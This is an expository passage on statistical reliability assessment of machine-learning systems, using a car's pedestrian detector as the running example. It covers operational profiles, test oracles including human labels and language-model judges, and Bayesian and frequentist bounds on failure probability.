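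The cars may record only the situations that the detector noticed. If it misses every wheelchair user, it will look from the logs as if wheelchair users never cross the road. The carmaker needs to find demands without relying on the detector, such as by using a second sensor, the driver's own sudden braking, or people who watch randomly chosen stretches of video. Zhao raises similar concerns about records from language models, where some groups of tasks appear rarely and users report only some of the failures.

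Records can also supply a profile without predefined classes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every recorded data point and adds the bumps together. For a single feature, the estimated density at x is

(1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xⱼ) / h)

where x₁ to xₙ are the n recorded points, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Where the records are dense, the bumps pile up and the estimate is high. If h is too small, the estimate treats every gap in the records as impossible, and if it is too large, real differences blur away.

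They tried this on a test problem from Siemens with points in a square. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into cells 0.004 wide, small enough that each should contain points with only one label. This gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). For each cell, they estimated the probability that the next point falls in it and the probability that the classifier mislabels such a point. Multiplying these two probabilities for each cell and adding the products across all cells gives the overall failure probability, as in the formula above.

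The same division with five features instead of two would need nearly a trillion cells, and a camera image has millions of pixels. Zhao and colleagues report that their case studies exposed this difficulty with scale. For the emergency brake, engineers would have to estimate densities over a few summary features, such as brightness, distance and walking speed, and hope that these capture what makes an image hard.

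The estimate also describes only the data used to make it. Zhao and colleagues assume in their example that the dataset is a random sample of use, but warn that this is often false of training data. Developers usually balance training data across categories because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not yet know how people will use the model. A training set in which half the images contain a pedestrian is sensible for learning, but using it as an operational profile would imply that a pedestrian is in front of the car half the time.

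### Reweighting test results to new conditions

Once testers know the failure rate in each class, they can work out the overall rate for any profile over the same classes without running more tests. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, imagine a car vision system that engineers test in Palo Alto and want to use in Seattle. Weather records show how much more often it rains in Seattle, so the engineers can give the rainy tests more weight.

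They tried the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 tests with conditions spread evenly, the robot succeeded in 90.35 percent, failed without causing harm in 4.18 percent, and hit the obstacle in 5.47 percent. They divided the conditions into 1,000 regions by the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. They then predicted the results for four new sets of conditions and ran 100,000 simulations of each to check the predictions.

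For example, in one of the four sets of conditions, all goals lie between 30 and 50 inches away, instead of between 0 and 50. Every collision in the original tests occurred when the goal was more than 38 inches away, and such goals are two and a half times as common under the new conditions. The predicted collision rate is therefore 2.5 times the original 5.47 percent, or about 13.7 percent. Across all four sets of conditions, the predictions for success, harmless failure and collision were within 2 percent of what the researchers then observed.

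That accuracy is good for a robot that fails one time in ten, but it wouldn't be enough for the pedestrian detector, which is allowed to miss only 1.5 percent of people. The simulation was also unusually favourable, because the researchers knew both profiles exactly and three numbers described everything that mattered apart from a little sensor noise. O'Brien and colleagues note that images are different, because many pictures match a description such as "a tree in the rain". If Seattle's rain is heavier than Palo Alto's, the failure rate measured on rainy days in Palo Alto will be too low for Seattle, and no reweighting will correct it.

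Every class also needs some tests. Wiesbrock would reuse a company's old test results by sorting them into the classes of the new profile, but a class that the old tests did not cover has no failure rate to reweight. A class with few tests is nearly as bad. If 10 of 1,000 old tests took place at night and a fifth of real demands do, each night test gets 20 times its original weight, so one more failure among the ten would raise the system's estimated failure rate by two percentage points.

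Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* provides a confidence bound for systems whose test profile differs from their profile in use. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) rescales a worst-case bound according to how much more or less often each segment of the code runs under the new profile. This method is hard to apply to a typical neural network, which runs the same calculations on every image, so the execution counts would be the same for easy and hard scenes.

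### What a wrong profile costs

Let P be the profile that the testers used and Q the real one. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one profile into the other. It is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no demands in common. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from demands on which the system works to demands on which it fails. The failure probability can therefore change by at most d.

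This limit is uncomfortably large for a reliable system. If testers measure a failure probability of 0.1 percent and the distance is 0.05, the real figure may be as high as 5.1 percent, or 51 times what they measured. An ordinary profile can come close to this limit. If it omits situations that make up 5 percent of real demands, and the detector fails in all of them, the real failure probability is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.095 percent.

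Testers can narrow the range if they know the system's failure rate in its worst class. The change is at most d times the difference between the highest and lowest class failure rates. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the detector fails on at most 10 percent of each class.

| Distance between the profiles | Highest failure probability after measuring 0.1% | The same if no class fails more than 10% of the time |
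|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 0.6% |

Tests for weak spots therefore also help support reliability claims. Evidence that the detector does reasonably well everywhere makes the claim less sensitive to mistakes in the profile, although these tests can't show how often the detector fails in use. The smaller range holds only if the classes cover all demands and the failure rate within each class stays the same, so engineers again face the problem of refining the classes.

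Nobody can calculate d exactly without knowing the real profile, but engineers can often give a range for each share. If between 15 and 30 percent of demands come at night, the detector's failure probability lies between 1.75 and 2.5 percent. A cautious carmaker would use the higher figure. Cao and colleagues do the same when planning tests for an unknown profile, choosing the plan that gives the best result under the worst profile within stated limits. This makes the claim more pessimistic, and a good detector can miss its target if the range is wide enough.

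### Rare conditions

A test set drawn from the profile contains few rare situations. If a man kneels to tie his shoe in one demand out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 situations has only about a 10 percent chance of including him. His absence hardly matters for the failure probability, because always missing him adds only 0.01 percentage points to a detector's failure rate. But there may be hundreds of such situations, and 500 of them, each equally rare, would make up 5 percent of all demands.

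Engineers won't think of all 500, but they can estimate how much the profile leaves out. They might have people check 2,000 randomly chosen braking situations and count those that match no class in the profile. If 12 don't match, about 0.6 percent of demands are outside the profile, give or take sampling error. The carmaker can then assume the worst and count every demand outside the profile as a failure. Engineers could use the same method to estimate what share of real situations a set of partial specifications covers.

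Some rare situations matter more than their frequency suggests. Hitting a child in a wheelchair, for example, does as much harm as hitting any other child. Wiesbrock describes an obstacle detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets its target while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often. He concludes that testers must show that it meets the target for each group. To do this, they fix the skin colour and draw everything else, such as the weather and the clothing, from that group's profile.

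Making separate claims about rare groups requires many more tests, because each group needs its own test set. Testers can include rare or difficult cases more often than they occur in operation and give them less weight afterwards, as long as they know how much they overrepresented those cases.

### Drift

Even an accurate profile goes out of date, for example when a town switches off its street lamps or a carmaker starts selling in a country with long winter nights. Zhao recommends that engineers date the profile, record its gaps, decide in advance which changes will lead to a new assessment, and do light monitoring between full rounds of testing. He developed these proposals for language models, whose use changes much faster than the way pedestrians cross the road.

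The carmaker could monitor drift by comparing each month's records with the profile. If 20 percent of demands normally come at night, it should expect about 200 night demands in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 13 if the demands are independent. A month with 260 is almost five standard deviations above that, which is unlikely to be chance. The new mix raises the detector's failure probability from 2 to 2.3 percent. If the month is December, the engineers should compare it with other Decembers before concluding that the change is permanent.

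The product can change the profile. Drivers who trust the emergency brake may watch the road less carefully, so the brake has to act in situations they used to handle themselves. Suppose demands double from 10 to 20 per million kilometres and all the additional ones occur by day, when the detector misses only 1 percent of people. Its failure probability falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, and it meets its target. But the number of people it misses rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per million kilometres. A carmaker should therefore monitor the number of demands as well as their proportions.

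The work a change requires depends on what changed. If the same situations occur in new proportions, reweighting the old results may be enough. If the carmaker retrains the detector, it can keep the profile but has to measure the failure rates again. If people start riding a kind of scooter that the old tests didn't include, the carmaker has to collect data on how often it appears and how often the detector fails on it.

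## Deciding whether an output is wrong without a specification

Testers can use an operational profile to choose which situations to run, but they still need a way to decide after each test whether the brake failed. They call this procedure the oracle. For ordinary software, it comes from the functional specification, which gives the expected result. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that many programs have no usable oracle, often because they were written to find an answer nobody knew. She called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if working out the right answer is too hard in practice.

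The pedestrian detector is an easier case, because most people can look at a picture and say whether somebody is in the road. Testing against a profile uses these judgments, so the carmaker needs verdicts only on the situations it has sampled, perhaps a few thousand, rather than a rule for every possible image. The oracle that gives these verdicts can miss failures and flag acceptable outputs, so Zhao treats it as a measurement separate from the failure itself.

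### Human labels

The usual oracle for a detector is a set of hand-drawn labels. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images. The 1,497 images they compared had 896 original labels. They found 42 missing pedestrians when they counted only large, clear figures outside the regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled, and 683 when they counted every figure that was more likely than not a pedestrian. Under fairly strict criteria, they concluded that at least 18 percent of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed.

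A missing label can make a test result wrong. If a person in an image is unlabeled, the tester records a correct answer when the detector misses the person and a false alarm when it finds them.

Relabelling a benchmark can change detectors' scores substantially. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all seven KITTI classes it studied and ended up with 60 percent more objects, partly because it included regions that had been left out before. The average precision of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 percent on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which can look for any object a user names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 percent. The paper describes the ranking of detectors as largely stable across its four datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first.

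Other test sets have similar problems. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification, and found about 12 percent of the labels incorrect. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of the 68. These rates are well above the 2021 estimate, cited in *Jais 3* (2026), of at least 3.3 percent on average across ten standard test sets. Researchers may choose to audit the sets they already suspect, so the higher rates may not be typical.

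Software can't yet do this checking alone. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven people spent about two years reviewing a collection of scanned documents and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of the test pages. An automatic method found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the wrong labels. The method looks for labels that a trained model rejects, but the model had learned from labels with the same mistakes.

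### Agreement among several people

Asking several people removes many careless mistakes. If three labellers each overlook 10 percent of pedestrians, independently of one another, a majority overlooks only

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. But if all three overlook the same people, such as those in dark coats at night, the majority overlooks 10 percent, just as each labeller does. This is the problem that two detectors with the same blind spot have. Volkov and colleagues warn that majority voting leaves systematic bias in place, and Zhao adds that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. A carmaker can find such a bias only with better evidence, such as a second sensor or a later image in which the person is closer.

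How the question is asked also matters. In the KITTI pedestrian study, labellers who answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred errors, even with 11 answers per figure. The researchers got better results by asking separately whether the figure was a real human and what it was doing, and by collecting more answers when people disagreed. This took about 78 seconds of labelling time per figure, compared with 38 for the single question.

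People also tend to accept a suggested answer. In the 2026 study, suggesting a class for kitchen objects raised the share of people who chose it by 16.8 percentage points. The researchers found no such effect on KITTI, but a carmaker would still be wise to hide the detector's answer from the people who check it.

### Comparison with another program

Testers can also run a second program on the same inputs and examine the cases where the two disagree. For a detector in a car, the second program can be much larger and use later images from the same drive, because it doesn't have to fit in the car or work in real time.

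Suppose two detectors each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and both fail together on 1 in 10,000. Comparing their outputs then exposes nine-tenths of the first detector's failures. If they always failed on the same demands, it would expose none. A disagreement also doesn't show which detector is wrong. In the first case, half the disagreements are failures of the second detector, so a person still has to check each one.

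Two object detectors rarely draw exactly the same box around an object, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) calls this oracle approximation. It cites an earlier study in which up to a quarter of the checks in the test code of deep learning libraries allowed a small difference from the expected value. Testers commonly require the area two boxes share to be at least half the total area they cover. A stricter tolerance produces more failures from the same detector.

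### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation, such as the requirement that a detector should keep its answers on slightly frosted images, links the right outputs for related inputs. T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed testing with such relations in 1998. A standard example is a program that calculates sines. The tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that

sin(π − x) = sin(x)

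for every x. If the program gives different results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, beyond rounding, at least one of them is wrong.

A tester can check the pedestrian detector by mirroring an image from left to right. If the detector draws a box centred 200 pixels from the left edge of the original, it should draw one centred 200 pixels from the right edge of the mirrored image. The tester can check this without knowing whether the image contains a person.

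Mirroring exposes a detector that finds people on the left pavement but not on the right. It can't expose errors that occur in both images, such as missing a wheelchair user. The expected relation between the outputs must also be right for the task. Mirroring doesn't change whether an image contains a person, but it turns a left arrow into a right arrow, so a program that reads road signs should not give the same answer for both images.

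The share of broken relations isn't a failure rate, but it sets a lower limit on one. Suppose the detector breaks the mirror relation in 4 percent of situations drawn from the profile. Each broken pair contains at least one wrong answer, so

failure rate on originals + failure rate on mirror images ≥ 4 percent

If the mirror images are no harder than the originals, the detector fails on at least 2 percent of demands, more than the 1.5 percent the carmaker allows. The mirror images may be harder, because they show traffic on the wrong side of the road and lettering backwards. Metamorphic tests can therefore sometimes show that a detector is too unreliable, but not that it is reliable enough.

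### Collisions and needless braking

The carmaker can also judge the whole car by what happens on the road. For autonomous vehicles, Zhao lists telemetry, reconstruction of events, safety rules and expert review as possible oracles. A collision is a failure however "pedestrian" is defined, and a simulator can record each one automatically because it tracks the position of every figure. Checking for collisions also avoids counting mistakes that don't matter, such as missing a person in one image and finding them in the next.

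On real roads, though, counting collisions misses most failures of the automatic brake. If the brake doesn't respond but the driver stops in time, or the pedestrian jumps back, there is no collision. If this happens nine times out of ten, counting collisions catches only a tenth of the failures. Sensors can detect hard braking, but somebody has to look at what was in front of the car to decide whether the braking was needless.

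Testers also learn little about causes from outcomes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, make this point about software agents that take orders. A tester can compare the final order in the database with the right one without judging the conversation, but the comparison doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Similarly, a collision doesn't show whether the detector, the controller or the brakes failed. The carmaker can estimate the car's reliability without knowing which of them failed, but it can't determine whether the detector's supplier has met its contract.

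### Language models as judges

When the outputs are text, testers increasingly use a language model to grade them, because it can read thousands of answers cheaply. Researchers have found that these judges may favour an answer for reasons other than quality, such as because it comes first, is longer, or was written by the same model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports all three effects in judges that process images as well as text, and padding an answer with extra words swayed these judges more than changing the order did. Testers can detect the effect of order by swapping the answers and judging again. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure because those answers may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

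These biases matter most when a judge compares two answers. To estimate a failure rate, the carmaker needs to know how many failures the judge misses and how many correct outputs it flags. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one person check labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. That person judged 10 percent of the labels incorrect. Two judges that can read images reported only 4 percent and missed most of the errors the person found.

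Zhang and colleagues studied a judge in commercial use at a company whose agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People read the agent's conversations in full and compared their findings with those of the automatic check that could block a release. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects.

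The language model had flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, of which 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. But its grading scheme had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release responded only to crashes, missing replies and fixed rules, not to these grades. This is one company's system and the samples are small, but it shows that an oracle can fail because of how its findings are graded and used, even if the model detects the problem.

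### How oracle errors distort the failure rate

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the oracle catches, and f the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. The tester then observes a failure rate of

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the detector fails on 0.1 percent of demands, and the oracle catches 90 percent of failures and flags 1 percent of correct outputs. In 100,000 tests, the detector fails 100 times and the oracle catches 90 of those failures. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs. The tester therefore counts 1,089 failures, a rate of about 1.09 percent, which is about eleven times the true rate. The same oracle distorts the estimated failure rate much less when failures are common.

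| True failure rate | Observed failure rate | Share of flagged outputs that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

As the detector improves, the observed rate levels off at the oracle's own false alarm rate. Guo found a similar pattern in ImageNet. Overall, 11.1 percent of the labels were wrong, but among the images where all 66 of his classifiers disagreed with the label, 61 percent were wrong.

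If testers know s and f, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) gives 0.001, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where tests also make both kinds of mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it in this form for language-model judges and assumes that s is greater than f. If s and f are equal, the oracle flags failures and correct outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about p. If they are close, dividing by s − f magnifies every error in the estimates.

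The correction is also unstable when failures are rare compared with false alarms. In the example, if the oracle really flags 0.9 percent of correct outputs but the testers believe it flags 1 percent, the corrected failure rate is slightly below zero. If it flags 1.1 percent, the corrected rate is 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate. Checking 10,000 correct outputs by hand would still leave a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in the estimate of f, as large as the failure rate.

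Those hours may be better spent labelling test situations directly. If people judge 10,000 randomly drawn demands without mistakes, the standard error of the failure rate is about 0.03 percentage points. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when a corrected model judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. They assume that the judge can label unlimited tests and that human verdicts are always correct. By their formula, a judge that is right about 99 percent of failures and 99 percent of correct outputs improves on human labels alone only if the failure rate is between about 1 and 99 percent. The pedestrian detector's target of 1.5 percent is barely inside that range, and a rate of 0.1 percent is well below it.

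As a compromise, people can recheck only the flagged outputs. In the example, they would look at 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000 and confirm 90 failures. Dividing by 0.9 then gives 100. A mistake about s now changes the estimate less. If the oracle caught 80 percent of failures, the estimate would rise only to about 113. But s is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are among 98,911 unflagged outputs. Zhang and colleagues' result of 2 out of 9 is consistent with a judge that catches anywhere from 6 to 55 percent of problems. When their check flagged nothing, no correction could recover the defect rate.

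The values of s and f also depend on the system under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two language models answered biology questions, and one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. A model judge's grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading the more accurate model's answers. A carmaker that retrains its detector therefore shouldn't assume that the oracle will catch the same share of the new detector's failures.

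### Whether case-by-case judgement is an implicit specification

If people can judge every output, they may seem to have an unwritten specification. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematics, that a function assigns a human verdict to every answer, with any disagreement already settled. If such a function exists, it determines which outputs are correct, as a functional specification does. But engineers can consult it only one case at a time. They can't read it before building the detector or prove anything from it.

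Annotators on the ImageNet project partly decided what the classes meant as they labelled, which gives a reason to doubt that the function exists before labelling starts. Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, then only objects that stand out at first glance, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each person looked. When the annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they accepted its answer about half the time.

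A project like this produces a partial specification that grows with each decision. This is enough to estimate a failure rate, provided the rules stay the same throughout the test. The rules also have to suit the purpose. In the KITTI pedestrian study, a figure counted as a pedestrian if it was a real human standing, walking or running. By that rule, a wheelchair user and a man kneeling to tie his shoe probably don't count, so a detector could miss both and still get a perfect score. Zhao recommends giving the grading rules their own version number, because changing them can change a system's measured reliability even when the system itself hasn't changed.

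### When competent judges disagree

Some disagreements remain even after people have looked carefully. Suppose the carmaker tests 1,000 situations. The labellers all agree that the detector failed in eight but are split over another 12, such as a shape behind a hedge that may be a child. The failure rate is 0.8 percent if none of the 12 count and 2 percent if all of them do, so whether the detector meets its 1.5 percent limit depends on how the 12 are counted. If half the labellers see a failure in each of the 12, averaging their votes gives 1.4 percent, and the detector passes.

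Running more tests won't settle this, because new situations will bring new disputes at about the same rate. The carmaker has to decide how to count disputed situations, preferably before it sees the results. A cautious carmaker would count a situation as a missed pedestrian if any competent labeller does, and would count braking as needless unless the labellers agree there was a reason for it.

The choice of probability threshold can matter as much as the quality of the detector. On KITTI, raising the required probability that a figure is a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the number of missing labels from 228 to 97, using the same images and labellers' answers. The people who judge outputs may also differ from the people the system serves. A safety engineer may accept a sudden stop for a plastic bag that a driver would call a failure, so the carmaker has to state whose judgement it will use.

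## From test results to a reliability claim

Suppose the carmaker has drawn braking situations from the operational profile, run the detector on them and counted its failures. It now wants to make a reliability claim, which is a bound on the failure probability with a confidence level, for a stated version, use and definition of failure. The simplest method treats each demand as a Bernoulli trial, a random event with two outcomes and a fixed chance of each. Zhao notes that this is valid only if testers draw the demands independently from one stable profile, leave the software unchanged, reset it between demands and have an accurate oracle. Running more tests doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong profile or a biased oracle.

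### How many tests without a failure

If the detector fails on a share p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The carmaker wants to claim that p is at most p₀. A detector worse than p₀ could still pass every test by luck, but the chance of that is below (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The carmaker chooses a risk α that it will accept, such as 5 percent, and runs enough tests to make

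(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

To claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 95 percent confidence, the carmaker needs 2,995 tests without a failure (−2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up). A claim of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 tests, while the detector's actual limit of 1.5 percent requires only 199. The number of tests is approximately 3/p₀, where p₀ is the claimed failure rate.

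Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 percent figure means an inadequate system would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this detector is adequate.

Good detectors often fail such a test too. A detector that fails once in 2,000 demands is twice as reliable as the 1 in 1,000 claim requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of handling 2,995 demands in a row without a failure. Even a detector ten times as reliable as required fails the test about one time in four.

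### What one failure does to the numbers

The carmaker can still make its claim after a failure, but it needs more tests. With one failure, the probability that has to stay below α is the chance of seeing at most one:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ + n × p₀ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

The table gives the number of tests for 95 percent confidence.

| Failures observed | To claim 1.5% | To claim 1 in 1,000 | To claim 1 in 10,000 |
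|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 315 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 418 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

One failure therefore increases the number of tests required by almost 60 percent. If the carmaker stops at 2,995 tests with one failure, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630.

It also has to decide before testing how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742. A detector that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands would pass the original test 5 percent of the time and the extended one another 2.6 percent of the time, so the real confidence is about 92 percent.

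An observed failure rate below the limit isn't enough either. In the earlier example, labellers agreed on eight failures in 1,000 situations and disagreed about another 12. With eight failures, the carmaker can claim a failure rate of at most 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, but nine would be too many. If it counts half the disputed cases, it has 14 failures, an observed rate of 1.4 percent. But a detector that fails on exactly 1.5 percent of demands would have 14 or fewer failures nearly half the time.

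### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis treats p itself as uncertain. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that p is at most p₀ is then

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

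For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent, this requires 2,994 tests, one fewer than before, but the conclusion is now about the detector itself. Given the prior, the detector has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target.

The same posterior gives the chance that the detector will also handle the next m demands without a failure:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 2,995 successes, the chance of another 2,995 is 2,996/5,991, or almost exactly one half. This is compatible with the 95 percent claim, because a detector that fails on average once in 2,000 demands satisfies the claim but will probably fail at least once in the next 2,995.

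The uniform prior gives half its weight to detectors that fail on more than half of all demands, which is implausible for a product nearly ready for sale. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to failure probabilities near 0 and 1. With that prior, the carmaker could stop after about 1,920 tests, a third fewer than with the uniform prior, without having learned anything more about the detector. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on assumptions like the choice of prior.

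### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only as much of a prior as they can justify. For example, the carmaker might be 80 percent confident, from design reviews and simulation, that the detector fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

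Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its weight on two values of p. If no test fails, 80 percent of the weight is on exactly 1 in 10,000, the least favourable value that the carmaker's statement allows. The other 20 percent is just above 1 in 1,000, where the detector narrowly misses the target and is hardest to catch. The odds in favour of the good detector therefore start at 4 to 1. Each test it passes multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. Confidence of 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the carmaker needs

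n = ln(19/4) / ln(0.9999/0.999)

which comes to 1,731 tests. The answer depends strongly on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With weak prior evidence, the method demands more tests than the ordinary formula, because it assumes the worst about everything the carmaker didn't specify.

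A single failure also sharply increases the number of tests needed. Zhao and colleagues add a floor, the lowest failure probability that anyone considers possible, since hardware can always break. Suppose the floor for the detector is 1 in 100,000. If one test fails, the worst prior moves the favourable 80 percent down to the floor, because a failure is least likely if the detector is excellent. The carmaker then needs 6,224 tests instead of 1,731. With a floor of 1 in a billion, it needs more than 15,000.

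The type of failure matters as well as the number. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't distinguish this case from one with four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad extend conservative inference to such logs and find that even assessors who try to use them cautiously can be dangerously optimistic. The carmaker should therefore log missed pedestrians and needless braking separately from the start.

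### When tests are not independent

Testers often collect situations in groups. Suppose the carmaker records 20 braking situations at each of 100 junctions, 2,000 in all. Situations at one junction share a background, a camera angle and perhaps a broken street lamp, so a detector that fails on one of them is more likely to fail on the others. The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if the results at a junction are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

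Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The number of failures among m situations at one junction then has the variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results adds ρσ². The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. With 20 situations per junction and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 2,000 observations therefore carry about as much information as 2,000/2.9, or 690, independent ones.

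If the detector passes all 2,000 tests, a tester who ignores the correlation will claim a failure probability of at most 0.15 percent. Using 690 tests instead raises the bound to 0.43 percent. This higher bound is approximate because the design effect describes the spread of a measured failure rate, not the chance of seeing no failures. Without any failures, the tester also can't estimate ρ from the results and has to take it from other data. Recording one situation at each of 2,000 junctions would largely avoid the correlation but would cost more.

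Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If the second is 50 percent, failures come in streaks of two on average, so a detector has about half as many streaks as one with the same overall failure probability whose failures are independent. An unreliable detector is then more likely to get through a fixed number of tests without failing, so the carmaker needs about 5,980 failure-free tests instead of 2,995 to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

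### The limit on what testing can show

A limit of 1.5 percent is modest. One engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed started with the goal that the whole car should hit an object at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a collision, or about 340 years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone can't establish what they called ultra-high reliability, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued the same. Part of Littlewood and Strigini's argument was that a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another thousand, so evidence that a system will run for a long time without failing requires a failure-free record of similar length. Butler and Finelli added that redundancy doesn't solve the problem,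 because confirming that two channels fail independently at such low rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

Researchers usually accept this arithmetic and add other evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that automated vehicles normally include safety subsystems for simple jobs such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers might build these without machine learning and verify them by established methods. The record of similar subsystems, verified in similar ways, could then justify some prior confidence.

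But that confidence has to be very high. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that the car hits an object at most once in 10 billion hours. Under the conservative formula, the assessor still needs 830 million failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most once in a billion hours. For targets this extreme, almost all the confidence has to come from the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that the other evidence must support very strong prior beliefs and that the method does not solve every problem of ultra-high dependability. The 1993 argument therefore still holds for testing alone, and the dispute is about how far anyone can trust the other evidence.

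That evidence is especially hard to obtain for a learned component, which has no functional specification to be verified against. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to supply it for classifiers. They extend the earlier method of dividing the input space into small cells and provide templates for using the resulting failure probability in a safety case. They tried the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. Tests on slight variations of known images can strengthen a prior, but they provide little evidence about scenes unlike any in the data, such as the detector's first image of a wheelchair user.

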